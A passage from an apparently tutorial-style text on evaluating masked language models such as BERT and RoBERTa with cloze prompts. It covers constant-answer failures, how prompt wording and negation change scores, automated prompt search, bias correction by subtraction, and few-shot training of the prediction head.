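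| Zero-shot accuracy on Age Comparison | Models |
|---|---|
| 49.4% | BERT-base, DistilBERT, T5-small, T5-base, T5 v1.1-small, T5 v1.1-xl |
| 50.6% | BERT-large, ALBERT v2-base, T5 v1.1-base |

DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. T5 is a family of models trained to restore missing stretches of text, and v1.1 is a revision of it.

Coincidence is a poor explanation. Judging by the scores, the test set probably has 500 items, so these models got 247 or 253 right. A model that guessed at random would get one of these two results about 7% of the time, so we would expect about two such models out of 29, not nine. The appendix also gives all nine models the same margin of error, 0.2 points, while the margins of other models with accuracies near 50% go up to 1.6. Models that always give the same answer should have identical margins, because their accuracy on any sample of the items depends only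 on how many of those items have each correct answer.

This is still not proof, because a model can get 253 of 500 items right with varied answers, and models from the same family may make similar errors. If the answers were constant, BERT-base and BERT-large must have given opposite words, since their scores match different answers. A list of the predictions would show whether the answers were constant. The table is also not entirely reliable, because a model called BART scores 86.0% in the main results but 49.4% in the appendix.

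The same pattern appears in two other tasks. When the models had to say which of two objects is larger, seven scored exactly 50.6% or 49.4%, and the majority baseline was again 50.6%. In Multi-hop Composition, they had to say whether the first, second or third person in a list is the oldest. Eight models scored 34.0%, which is the majority baseline, seven scored 33.8%, and one scored 32.2%. These three scores add up to exactly 100%, as the shares of three possible answers would, so more than half of the models may each have given the same position for every list.

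GPT-2 may also have given the same answer to every input in some tests of synonyms and antonyms. Lialin and colleagues tried to improve its results on Antonym Negation by rewriting the task as yes-or-no questions, such as "It was really insane. Was it really sane?". They tested four wordings with four sizes of the model. Five of the 16 scores were exactly 50.2% or 49.8%, the scores a model would get by always answering "yes" or always answering "no". If that happened, these five scores are weak evidence of whether GPT-2 can tell synonyms from antonyms, and the AUC would be a better measure.

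## Changing the wording of the prompt

When a model gives the same answer for every subject, the simplest remedy is to reword the prompt. Small changes can turn a useless prompt into a good one. But rewording can also raise a score by steering the model towards common answers, so a tester needs to know why the score rose.

### A missing full stop

Lialin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on one test from 3% to 52.9% by adding a full stop after the blank. The test comes from *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019), which adapted three tests from psychology experiments. This one has 34 short passages whose last word people can usually guess. In one, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing that ___. The answer is "lipstick", and BERT is marked correct if the word is among its top five predictions. With the full stop, BERT got 18 passages right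 instead of one.

In rOpenSci's *Using a Bert model to get the predictability of words*, BERT-base predicts a full stop for the blank in "The apple doesn't fall far from the ___", with a probability of 94%. Five other punctuation marks and symbols come next, and "tree" is seventh, with 0.02%. When the prompt has a full stop after the blank, "tree" comes first, with 50%.

The last token of a sentence in BERT's training text is nearly always punctuation, so BERT tends to predict a punctuation mark when a prompt ends at the blank. It still has the information needed to predict the missing word. With two blanks and no full stop, BERT-base puts "tree" in the first blank, with a probability of 48%, and a full stop in the second.

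Without a full stop after the blank, a model sometimes predicts an unsuitable word rather than punctuation. In the blog post *Can you use BERT to generate text?* (2019), BERT-base completed "he was still very ___" with "hungry" when a full stop followed and with "much" when none did.

Limiting the model to a set of candidate words somewhat reduces the effect of a final full stop, because the model can't answer with punctuation. On the oLMpics tasks, where the model chooses among a few words, Lialin and colleagues found that a final full stop changed accuracy by more than ten points in only 6% of cases across all models and tasks.

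Cao, Yamada and colleagues put nothing after the blank in their synonym and antonym prompts. This may have lowered BERT's and RoBERTa's scores relative to Llama's, although the answers printed for BERT are words, not punctuation marks.

### "A" or "an"

An article before the blank excludes many answers. In Ettinger's test, BERT-large's top five answers for "A hammer is a ___" were "hammer", "tool", "weapon", "nail" and "device", while those for "A hammer is an ___" were "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive". A template that always has "a" makes it very hard for the model to answer "animal" or "instrument".

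Choosing the article that fits the correct answer causes a different problem, because it gives a clue. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) did this in a test with nine categories: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable. Only "insect" takes "an", so it is the only grammatical answer on the list for "A bumblebee is an ___", and a model could choose it without knowing anything about bumblebees.

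Cao, Yamada and colleagues, who combined the predictions for both articles, weighted them by how common each article is:

p(w) = q · p(w | "a") + (1 − q) · p(w | "an")

Here q is the share of "a" among all uses of "a" and "an" in a large collection of American English. Suppose q is 0.85, and the model gives "tool" a probability of 0.30 after "a" and "instrument" a probability of 0.50 after "an". The combined probabilities are 0.255 for "tool" and 0.075 for "instrument", so "tool" ranks first. With equal weights, "instrument" would rank first, by 0.25 to 0.15. The choice of weights can therefore change the answer, and overall frequencies are only a rough guide to which article a particular sentence needs.

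Combining prompts with different articles doesn't always raise the score. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, averaged BERT-base's predictions for "x is a ___", "x is an ___" and "x is a type of ___". With an answer key that accepted only one category per word, the average scored 29.8%, against 30.3% for "x is a ___" alone. When they also accepted the broader categories in WordNet and ignored answers that repeated the subject, the average scored 53.0%, against 46.6% for "x is a ___" alone. Averaging produced more answers like "animal", which were often true but missing from the first key.

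### Asking for a category in other ways

Ravichander and colleagues tested BERT on 576 nouns, in the singular ("A robin is a ___") and in the plural ("Robins are ___"). BERT chose among the nine categories and was right 67.5% of the time in the singular and 44.1% in the plural. For example, it completed "cars are ___" with "trees". It got both versions right for only 36.6% of the nouns.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that success on such prompts doesn't show systematic knowledge of categories. But the wording of the prompts probably explains part of the drop. The plural has no article, so it lacks the clue that points to the answer for insects. "Robins are" also does little to signal that the blank should be a category. When they cut the prompt down to the noun and a blank, as in "robin ___", BERT scored 30.6% in the singular and 39.8% in the plural. Adding "is a" therefore raised the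 score by 37 points, compared with only 4 for "are".

Hanna and Mareček compared more templates, using 863 words from 25 categories. The table shows BERT-base's P@1 before and after they removed answers that repeated the subject.

| Template | All answers | Without repeated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| "A x is a type of ___" | 16.2% | 31.4% |
| "A x is a ___" | 30.3% | 38.7% |
| "My favorite ___ is a x" | 35.7% | 35.7% |
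| "a ___, such as a x" | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| "A x is a ___. So is a y" | 51.7% | 57.4% |

"Type of" states the relation most explicitly but has the lowest score. Hanna and Mareček suggest that this construction is rarer in the training text. BERT also repeats the subject more often with this prompt, while it hardly ever does so with "My favorite ___ is a x". "Such as" works well, probably because writers often use it to introduce examples of a category.

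The highest score comes partly from extra information, because y is another word from the correct category. Choosing y automatically, as the word with the most similar vector, lowered the score from 51.7% to 41.2%.

### Adding "not"

Negating a prompt tests whether the model uses the whole prompt or only its most prominent words. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted a word such as "not" into LAMA's templates and compared the answers with the originals. BERT-large's top answer stayed the same for 45.0% of the many-to-one facts in T-REx, 54.2% of the many-to-many facts and 22.7% of the one-to-one facts. For "Birds cannot ___", its top answer was "fly", with a probability of about 74%, higher than the 61% it gave "fly" for "Birds can ___".

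A repeated answer isn't always false. If a model wrongly gives Paris as the place where someone died, then "did not die in Paris" is true. The overlap therefore measures how little "not" affects the answer, rather than how often the model produces a false statement.

Kassner and Schütze also compared how BERT ranked all the answers. For most relations, adding "not" changed the ranking less than replacing the subject did. Some answers did change sensibly. For example, adding "not" to "Lexus is owned by ___" changed BERT-large's top answer from "Toyota" to "Ferrari".

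Ettinger tested two sizes of BERT on 18 nouns, comparing the probabilities of a true and a false completion for each. In "A robin is a ___", both models gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree", and they ranked the true completion higher for all the other nouns too. Both still ranked "bird" above "tree" in "A robin is not a ___", and they got all the other negated sentences wrong as well.

Part of the trouble may be that few people would say "A robin is not a tree". Ettinger also tried sentences that psychologists had written to sound natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", with "easy" and "difficult" as the choices. BERT-large chose the true word in all of the negated natural sentences and 75% of the affirmative ones. It chose the wrong word in all of the less natural negated sentences, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___". Ettinger attributes the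 difference to how often similar statements occur in the training text. The percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so each seems to be based on only eight sentences.

RoBERTa-large changed its answer in a third of cases when the sentence was negated. Lialin and colleagues take this as a sign that masked models may be able to learn to be sensitive to negation, but a changed answer isn't necessarily a better one. When RoBERTa-large chose between the true and the false completion, it was right for 66.7% of the affirmative sentences and 33.3% of the negated ones. These scores add up to 100%, as they would for a model that ignored "not" and chose the same word both times.

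These two-word scores may also contain an error. On the 34 passages with the lipstick example, RoBERTa-large had the expected word in its top five 82.4% of the time, but reportedly ranked it above the wrong candidates only 29.4% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile.

Kassner and Schütze also tested whether training on more negated text would help. They trained a BERT-base model from scratch on artificial sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", built from ten pairs of antonyms, with as many negative sentences as positive ones. The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of new ones. After they trained it further to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. BERT's architecture can therefore handle negation, but in this experiment, training the model to fill in blanks wasn't enough to teach it negation.

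### Misleading words

Kassner and Schütze also put a wrong answer in front of the prompt, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They call this mispriming, after "priming", the psychological term for one stimulus influencing the response to the next. They used only prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The table shows how many percentage points it fell.

| Facts | Random word | Correct answer for another subject | High-ranked wrong answer | Same, with 20 sentences in between |
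|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Google-RE, birthplaces | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |

The high-ranked wrong answers are words that BERT-large had ranked near the top for the original prompt. Before mispriming, for example, it correctly gave Moscow as Anatoly Alexine's birthplace and ranked Kiev second. With "Kiev?" in front of the prompt, it gave Kiev a probability of almost 100%. Putting 20 neutral sentences, such as "Good to know.", between the word and the prompt helped only a little for birthplaces.

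BERT's general tendency to copy visible words doesn't fully explain this, because a random word reduced accuracy much less. The result also suggests that BERT-large's knowledge of birthplaces was weaker than its knowledge of one-to-one facts such as capitals, where it kept about 70% of its correct answers. That fits the evidence that BERT often guesses birthplaces from names.

Ordinary sentences can mislead the model too, even without a stray word followed by a question mark. BERT completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ___" with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem". A template that contains a possible answer is therefore risky even if it reads naturally.

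### Searching for better prompts

Researchers can also use a program to find the wording. LPAQA (Jiang et al., 2020) starts from known facts, each linking a pair such as Dante and Florence. It finds Wikipedia sentences that mention both and turns the words between the names into a template. It also paraphrases templates by translating them into another language and back. The tester then keeps the template that does best on a set of training facts, or combines the predictions of many templates. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) note in *How to Query Language Models?* that the combined version uses up to 40 paraphrases, each requiring another run of the model.

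AutoPrompt, from Shin and colleagues in the same year, generates prompts automatically, so nobody has to write them. It gives each relation a fixed number of "trigger" tokens and improves them one at a time. It uses the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to small changes in a token's vector, to find replacements that are likely to make the correct answers more probable. It then tries the most promising ones on the training facts and keeps a replacement if it helps. The resulting prompts often make no sense to a reader.

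OptiPrompt replaces the words of the prompt with vectors that match no token, which is possible because the encoder works with vectors. It adjusts these vectors to make the correct answers to the training facts more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because the vectors can store information about the answers, researchers also test the method on models with random weights.

Cao, Lin and colleagues compared two of these methods against handwritten templates, using BERT-large and LAMA's T-REx facts. LPAQA's mined templates raised P@1 by about 9 points, and AutoPrompt raised it by 10.

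Adolphs and colleagues got a similar gain without a search by putting examples in the prompt, as in "Ronaldo plays for Portugal. Neuer plays for ___". The example shows that the answer should be a country, not a club. With ten examples about similar subjects, BERT-large's score on T-REx rose from 32.5% to 44.8%, slightly above its score with LPAQA's combined paraphrases. But its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.7% on one-to-one relations and from 10.5% to 7.0% on Google-RE.

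An example added to the prompt can also contain the answer. BERT-large's top answer for "Rodmarton is a ___" was "farmer", though Rodmarton is an English village. With "Nantmor is a village" in front, it answered "village" with a probability of 75.5%, but it could have copied the word. An example about an airport is a fairer test. With that in front, the top answers were "town" (16.9%) and "village" (14.7%).

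Cao, Lin and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt mainly helps the model give the right type of answer. Among words of that type, the correct one rose or fell in rank more or less at random.

### Better questions or better guesses

Cao, Lin and colleagues argue that the searched templates score higher because they match the test's answers more closely, not because they draw out more knowledge. For each set of templates, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prompt-only distribution and the distribution of correct answers in LAMA. A smaller divergence means a closer match.

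| Relation | Template | P@1 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 | handwritten | 30.4% | 12.27 |
| All 41 | LPAQA, mined | 39.5% | 10.40 |
| All 41 | AutoPrompt | 40.4% | 10.27 |
| Work location | "x used to work in y" (handwritten) | 11.0% | 19.07 |
| Work location | "x was born in y" (mined) | 40.3% | 2.21 |
| Citizenship | "x is y citizen" (handwritten) | 0.0% | 24.67 |
| Citizenship | "x returned to y" (mined) | 43.6% | 6.32 |

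When BERT is tested on where people worked, the template "X was born in y" scores almost four times as high as the template about work. Some of the correct answers may draw on real information about the person, since many people work where they were born. The very low divergence suggests that the template also scores well because the cities BERT favours after "was born in" are the common work locations in LAMA.

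A search can pick such a template even if it has no preference for wrong questions. In an invented example, 40 of 100 people worked in Paris. With template A, the model names the right city for a quarter of the people in each city and otherwise gives words such as "film". With template B, it does this for only a tenth of the people in each city and answers "Paris" for everyone else. Template A scores 25%. Template B gets all 40 Paris workers and six of the other 60 right, so it scores 46% and the search keeps it. On a test with 50 equally common cities, template A would still score 25%, but template B would score about 12%.

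The citizenship templates suggest a more innocent explanation. "X is ___ citizen" calls for a word like "French", but LAMA's answers are names of countries, so even a model that had learned every fact would score close to zero. "X returned to ___" can be completed with a country name. Adolphs and colleagues found the same mismatch in "X is affiliated with the ___ religion", which calls for "Christian" when the expected answer is "Christianity". This relation improved the most both with their examples and with LPAQA's paraphrases.

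Fixing the grammar and favouring common answers both lower the divergence, so we can't tell from the divergence which of them raised the score. The claim that better templates only overfit the benchmark is therefore too strong in general, though it fits the work-location template well. A balanced test such as WIKI-UNI can separate the two explanations, because a template should keep its lead there if it corrects the form of the answer, but not if it only favours common answers.

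The evidence of guessing is more direct for OptiPrompt. Xu and colleagues found that its prompts score about three times as high as handwritten ones even when the subject is left out.

### Testing with several wordings

A tester can avoid much of this by writing several paraphrases before seeing any results and reporting the results for all of them. How the tester summarizes those results matters, as this invented example with three templates for capitals shows.

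| Country | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris | Paris | 3 of 3 |
| Kenya | Nairobi | Nairobi | Mombasa | 1 of 3 |
| Italy | Rome | Milan | Rome | 1 of 3 |
| Peru | Lima | Quito | Bogotá | 0 of 3 |

The best template scores 100%, the average is 67%, and the model is right with all three templates for only 25% of the countries. Agreement between paraphrases, often called consistency, is the share of template pairs that give the same answer. With k templates, each subject has k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Here 5 of the 12 pairs agree, so consistency is 42%.

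A consistency score needs an accuracy score beside it, since a model that answered "Paris" for every country and every template would be 100% consistent. Low consistency is easier to interpret, because it means that the answer often depends on the wording. Consistency can also help in judging single answers. Kissling and colleagues got much better confidence estimates by lowering a model's confidence when its answers to five templates disagreed.

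Scores can vary widely between templates, even for newer models. Cao, Yamada and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 29 points higher on antonyms with its best template than on average. They also tested whether the variance of the P@1 scores differed between templates. On every relation, it did for at least four of the six models, but they found no good evidence that it did for people. This test can miss real differences in accuracy, because right-or-wrong scores have the same variance at 30% accuracy as at 70%.

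Reporting only the best template's score also tends to overstate accuracy, because the best score is partly luck. If nine templates each had a true accuracy of 50% and were tested on 91 words, as many as the antonym test had, the best of them would score about 58% on average, assuming their errors were independent. Real templates share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of templates. A model tested with twenty templates therefore has an advantage over one tested with three.

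To remove this advantage, the tester can choose the wording on one set of facts and report the score on another set that shares no subjects with it. But if both sets come from the same skewed source, a template like "x was born in y" will score well on both, because Paris is a common answer in both. Choosing the wording on facts whose answers are equally common guards against this.

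## Correcting for the prompt's bias without training

A tester who can't find an unbiased template can keep a biased one and correct its predictions without any training examples. The tester runs the prompt once without a subject to see which answers the template favours by itself, then removes that preference from every prediction made with a subject.

### The subtraction

Each candidate word w gets a corrected score:

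r(w) = log p(w | subject and template) − log p(w | template alone)

The second term comes from the prompt-only distribution. The score is positive if adding the subject makes the word more likely, and the word with the highest score becomes the answer.

The table applies this to the template "X is affiliated with the ___ religion". The numbers are invented, though BERT-base also gives "Christian" a probability of about 90% when the template has no subject.

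| Word | Probability without a person | Probability with a person | Ratio | r(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.12 |
| Muslim | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.00 | 1.10 |

The uncorrected answer is "Christian". The corrected answer is "Muslim", because the person's name tripled that word's probability and slightly lowered the other's.

The formula is an estimate of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

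PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

Here x is the subject and y is the answer. In true PMI, p(y) is the average of p(y | x) over all subjects, weighted by how common each subject is. A model's prediction for a prompt with an empty subject can be far from that average, which causes many of the method's failures.

### Where the method comes from

Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, used this formula with BERT-large to separate true commonsense statements from false ones. They multiplied the first term by a weight λ, so the subtraction removes 1/λ of the template's preference, or all of it when λ = 1. With their best method of writing sentences, they chose λ = 1.55 for statements from ConceptNet, which removes about 65% of the preference, and λ = 4 for statements mined from Wikipedia, which removes 25%.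 In the religion example, the answer changes to "Muslim" once more than 58% of the preference is removed. All their variants use the subtraction, so their results don't show how much it helped.

*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) used the same log ratio to measure gender bias in BERT. It compared the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer" with its probability when "programmer" was masked too.

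The two best-known versions came later and were developed on causal models. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use*. This method divides each answer's normal probability by its probability when the model is given a content-free input such as "N/A". Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms, so the ranking matches that of r(w). For LAMA, they replaced the subject with the content-free input, as in "N/A was born in". Zero-shot accuracy rose from 14.0% to 22.7% for a GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters and from 23.5% to 30.1% for the largest GPT-3. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the gain disappeared.

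*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) proposed domain-conditional PMI because an answer loses probability to other ways of saying the same thing, as "computer" does to "PC". In one example, the question is what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The best option listed is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives a higher probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed. Domain-conditional PMI divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". This helps answers that were improbable only because of their wording.

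The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions in OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on those in ARC Easy. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among ARC Easy's answers and suspect that its correct answers tend to be likely even without the question, in which case the correction removed useful information.

### Results on BERT and RoBERTa

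Xu and colleagues tested the correction on masked models with LAMA and its balanced version, WIKI-UNI. They subtract vectors instead of log probabilities. Let z be the prediction head's output at the blank, and z₀ the same output when a mask token replaces the subject. They score each word using the difference:

(z − z₀) · e(w)

This gives nearly the same ranking as r(w). Subtracting a word's score without the subject from its score with the subject cancels the word's bias b(w) and leaves only this product. The softmax then shifts every word's log probability by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking. The rankings can differ only if the output layer adds b(w) back after the subtraction.

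The models chose from lists of suitable words. The table gives P@1 before and after the correction.

| Model | Templates | LAMA before | LAMA after | WIKI-UNI before | WIKI-UNI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | handwritten | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| BERT-base | OptiPrompt | 49.7% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| BERT-large | handwritten | 38.7% | 32.2% | 22.6% | 26.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | handwritten | 36.4% | 30.7% | 20.1% | 24.0% |
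| Llama 2, 7 billion | handwritten | 51.9% | 48.4% | 27.5% | 31.9% |

After the correction, accuracy rose by about four points on WIKI-UNI and fell on LAMA. OptiPrompt's lead over handwritten templates on LAMA shrank from 12.6 points to 1.7, which supports the suspicion that most of the lead came from favouring common answers.

Xu and colleagues argue that the only points the models lose on LAMA are ones they had gained through lucky guesses. The size of the drop is consistent with this: with both handwritten templates and OptiPrompt, BERT-base lost slightly fewer points than it would score by always giving the answer the template is most biased towards. But the figures would look much the same if the correction also removed answers based on what the model had learned about the subject. For example, a model that has learned that someone is Christian can lose that answer because the template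 is already biased towards it.

They also removed every LAMA fact whose answer was among the 32 words that its template favours most. On the remaining facts, just under half of the total, the correction raised BERT-base's accuracy by up to 10.8 points. This result isn't conclusive, because the filter removes the facts that the correction is most likely to harm.

### When the template's preference is right

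By Bayes' rule, p(w | subject) is proportional to p(subject | w) · p(w), so dividing by p(w) ranks words by p(subject | w). The corrected answer is therefore the word that makes the subject most likely, which may not be the most likely word given the subject. If the model's 80% and 15% in the religion example are accurate, then among 100 such people, "Christian" is right for 80 and the corrected answer, "Muslim", for only 15.

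The correction suits tests such as WIKI-UNI and BEAR, where every answer is correct equally often. On a test where some answers are correct more often than others, it can discard true information about which answers are common, so a tester should report scores with and without the correction.

The correction improved GPT-3's performance on LAMA even though LAMA is skewed. This may be because GPT-3 could answer with any token, so the correction could also lower the ranking of general words like "the". The word lists that Xu and colleagues used had already excluded such words.

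Reducing the bias doesn't have to lower the LAMA score. Wang and colleagues trained the prompt's vectors to make the model's predictions more even when the subject was missing, while still scoring correct answers highly. BERT-base's accuracy with P-tuning rose slightly, from 49.4% to 50.4%. Unlike subtraction, this method needs several hundred training facts per relation.

### Choosing the empty subject

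Zhao and colleagues compared content-free inputs on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news by topic. The table gives the accuracy with some of these inputs.

| Content-free input | Sentiment | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| The mask token's name, as text | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| Nothing | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| These three, averaged | 79.0% | 66.5% |
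| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| A string of random letters | 79.3% | 64.5% |

Every choice worked better than no correction, but the best and worst were nine or ten points apart. Averaging over several inputs is a sensible default, since it did well on both tasks.

With masked models, a poor choice of reference can make results worse. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2023), in *Unleashing the Multilingual Encoder Potential*, tested corrections on 11 classification tasks turned into cloze prompts, such as a product review followed by "All in all, it was ___", with "good" and "bad" as candidates. Their versions of contextual calibration and domain-conditional PMI both rank the candidates by the ratio of each one's probability in the full prompt to its probability in a reference prediction. Contextual calibration uses the prediction for a lone mask token as the reference, while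 domain-conditional PMI uses the prediction for the template without a text. A further version uses the average prediction over all the test inputs. The table gives the average score over the tasks.

| Reference | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.2 | 41.3 |
| Lone mask token | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| Template without a text | 43.7 | 43.4 |
| Average over the test inputs | 51.1 | 51.0 |

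Correcting with the lone mask token lowered RoBERTa's accuracy at sorting questions by topic from 32.4% to 15.2%. On the product reviews, BERT gave "good" a probability of 0.92 for a lone mask token, so the correction chose "good" only when its probability for a review was above 0.92. The best cut-off was about 0.96, and this small difference matters because so many of BERT's predictions are close to 1. Accuracy was 61.7% with the lone mask token and 70.8% with the empty template.

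The average over real inputs probably works best because it includes whatever those inputs have in common. Cao, Lin and colleagues found that in relations where the prompt-only distribution differs most from the model's normal predictions, the difference comes mainly from the type of subject. A mask token doesn't indicate whether the subject is a person or a city, so it can't reveal a bias that every person's name triggers. However, computing the average requires a whole set of test inputs, though not their answers. The average also includes true base rates, which the correction then removes.

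"N/A" isn't always neutral either. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that in a test of whether a sentence answers a question, replacing both with "N/A" biases the model towards "entailment", apparently because the two texts match. The same could happen in Antonym Negation, since replacing both words with "N/A" would give the model two identical words, which resemble a pair of synonyms.

The number of mask tokens can also vary. Wang and colleagues use one mask token for each token in the subject, so long names and short names get different references. Using a single mask token would give all subjects the same reference.

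### Rare words

Because r(w) depends on a ratio, a word with a very low probability can get the highest score after a tiny increase. Suppose the religion example also includes "Jain", with an invented probability of 0.0001 without the person and 0.0005 with the person. Its corrected score is 1.61, which is higher than the 1.10 for "Muslim".

A short candidate set keeps out most such words. Removing only part of the bias, as Feldman and colleagues did, also helps. Another option is to subtract the probabilities themselves. "Muslim" then gains 0.10, "Jain" gains 0.0004 and "Christian" loses 0.10, so "Muslim" ranks first. Zhao and colleagues found that subtraction worked better when the model could answer with any token, while division worked better for choosing among a few labels.

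Answers of several tokens make the problem much worse. A long answer's probability is a product of several numbers below 1, so it is often tiny when the prompt has no subject, and dividing by it gives a huge ratio. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on eight classification datasets with labels of different lengths, using the F1 score, which combines how many of a label's cases the model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. Contextual calibration lowered the average F1 of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from 54.2 to 15.4. When they took the geometric mean of each label's token probabilities before dividing, the average F1 rose to 63.5.

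### Moving the cut-off

With two candidates, the correction subtracts d₀ from the difference between their scores, d, where d₀ is the difference without a subject. If each template has one reference, this moves the cut-off on d from 0 to d₀ for every item and leaves the AUC unchanged.

In the earlier example with six age comparisons, a cut-off of 2.0 made all of Model 1's answers right but lowered Model 2 from three right answers to two. The estimate also has to be good, since Model 1 gets only four right if d₀ is 1.2.

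Guo and Yuan (2026) found both outcomes in much larger models in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*. They tested how well three masked diffusion models and two causal ones, each with eight or nine billion parameters, classified sentences. The prompts contained eight solved examples, and the labels were pairs of words such as "positive" and "negative" or "circle" and "square". In 45 of 86 combinations of model and label pair, the model gave nearly the same answer to every sentence and its accuracy was close to chance.

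Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 cases. Subtracting the model's score for the same sentence without the solved examples repaired only four, perhaps because that score also contains some of the model's response to the sentence. Subtracting the average score over the test sentences balanced the answers in all 45 cases and restored accuracy in 36. The balance alone means little, since subtracting an average leaves roughly as many scores above zero as below. But the restored accuracy is evidence that, in those 36 cases, a constant answer had hidden a usable response to the sentence.

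In the other nine cases, Guo and Yuan found no information about the sentence in the scores after removing the average. A tester can spot such cases before correcting anything, because their AUC is close to 0.5.

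## Training only the prediction head on a few examples

Subtracting the prompt's bias from a two-word choice only moves the cut-off between the words, so it can't help when their scores carry no information about the question. The encoder's vector at the blank may still hold that information in a form that the pretrained prediction head doesn't use. A tester can look for it by training the head on solved examples while keeping the encoder fixed.

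Talmor and colleagues use this method, head fine-tuning, because a model may fail zero-shot because of how the prompt is worded. A program fills in their templates, and the resulting sentences can be ungrammatical or unlike the model's training text. They assume a model with useful vectors needs only a few examples to adjust to such sentences, so they look at how quickly accuracy rises as well as how high it gets.

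Zero-shot scores can also depend on when pretraining stops. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Probing Across Time*, 2021) trained a RoBERTa-base model and tested about 62 copies saved during training. Accuracy on Antonym Negation rose quickly, fell for the rest of the first half of training, and started rising again towards the end. On Always-Never, accuracy was highest before training began. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't store its knowledge of antonyms stably. But they tested the model on these tasks only zero-shot, so the knowledge may have stayed in the encoder while its link to words like "not" and "really" changed. Training a head on each saved copy could distinguish between the two explanations.

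### Setting up the training

The tester first limits the output to the candidate words by adding minus infinity to every other word's score before the softmax, which gives those other words a probability of zero.

For each training example, the encoder produces the vector h at the blank, and the head turns h into a probability for each candidate. Training minimizes the same loss as pretraining but changes only the head's parameters. Because the encoder is fixed, the tester can compute h once for each example and store it, so repeated runs take little compute.

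The head starts from its pretrained weights, so the zero-shot score is a natural first point on the learning curve. A head with random weights would first have to learn to use h. When Talmor and colleagues recast the age comparison in a question format that requires a new head, the models needed more examples, although RoBERTa-large still learned fastest.

For most tasks, they trained on 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. Results from so few examples can vary by chance, so they repeated the training with several random seeds and averaged the accuracy.

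The test items should contain words or values that the head hasn't seen in training. For Age Comparison, Talmor and colleagues trained on ages from 43 to 120 and tested on ages from 15 to 38. For object size comparison, they trained on animals and tested on other objects, such as the sun. They don't describe a similar separation for Antonym Negation, so a word like "hot" may appear in both training and test sentences.

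If training goes on too long, the head can fit the examples too closely and get worse on everything else. He, Cho and Glass (2021) had this problem in *An Empirical Study on Few-shot Knowledge Probing for Pretrained Language Models*, where they used 10, 20 or 40 example facts per relation from LAMA to train RoBERTa-large. They held back 5, 10 and 10 of these facts, respectively, to choose settings and decide when to stop, and trained on the rest. They were right to count the held-back facts as examples, because the model's final weights depend on them too.

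### Two ways to summarize a learning curve

Talmor and colleagues summarize each curve with two numbers. MAX is the highest accuracy at any training size. WS is an average of the accuracies, weighted toward the small training sets. This table shows both numbers for two invented models.

| Training examples | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.23 | 55% | 78% |
| 125 | 0.20 | 60% | 80% |
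| 250 | 0.17 | 66% | 81% |
| 500 | 0.14 | 72% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 77% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 80% | 82% |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 82% | 82% |
| WS | | 66.6% | 80.5% |
| MAX | | 82% | 82% |

For Model A, the calculation is:

WS = 0.23 × 55 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.17 × 66 + 0.14 × 72 + 0.11 × 77 + 0.08 × 80 + 0.07 × 82 = 66.6

Both models end at 82%, but Model B nearly reaches that level after 62 examples, and its WS is 14 points higher. Talmor and colleagues would conclude that Model B's vectors were better suited to the task before training.

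Neither WS nor MAX can replace the curve. A model that scored 66.6% at every training size, and so learned nothing after the first 62 examples, would have the same WS as Model A. MAX is the best of up to seven scores on the same test items, so chance tends to push it slightly too high.

### How many parameters for how many examples

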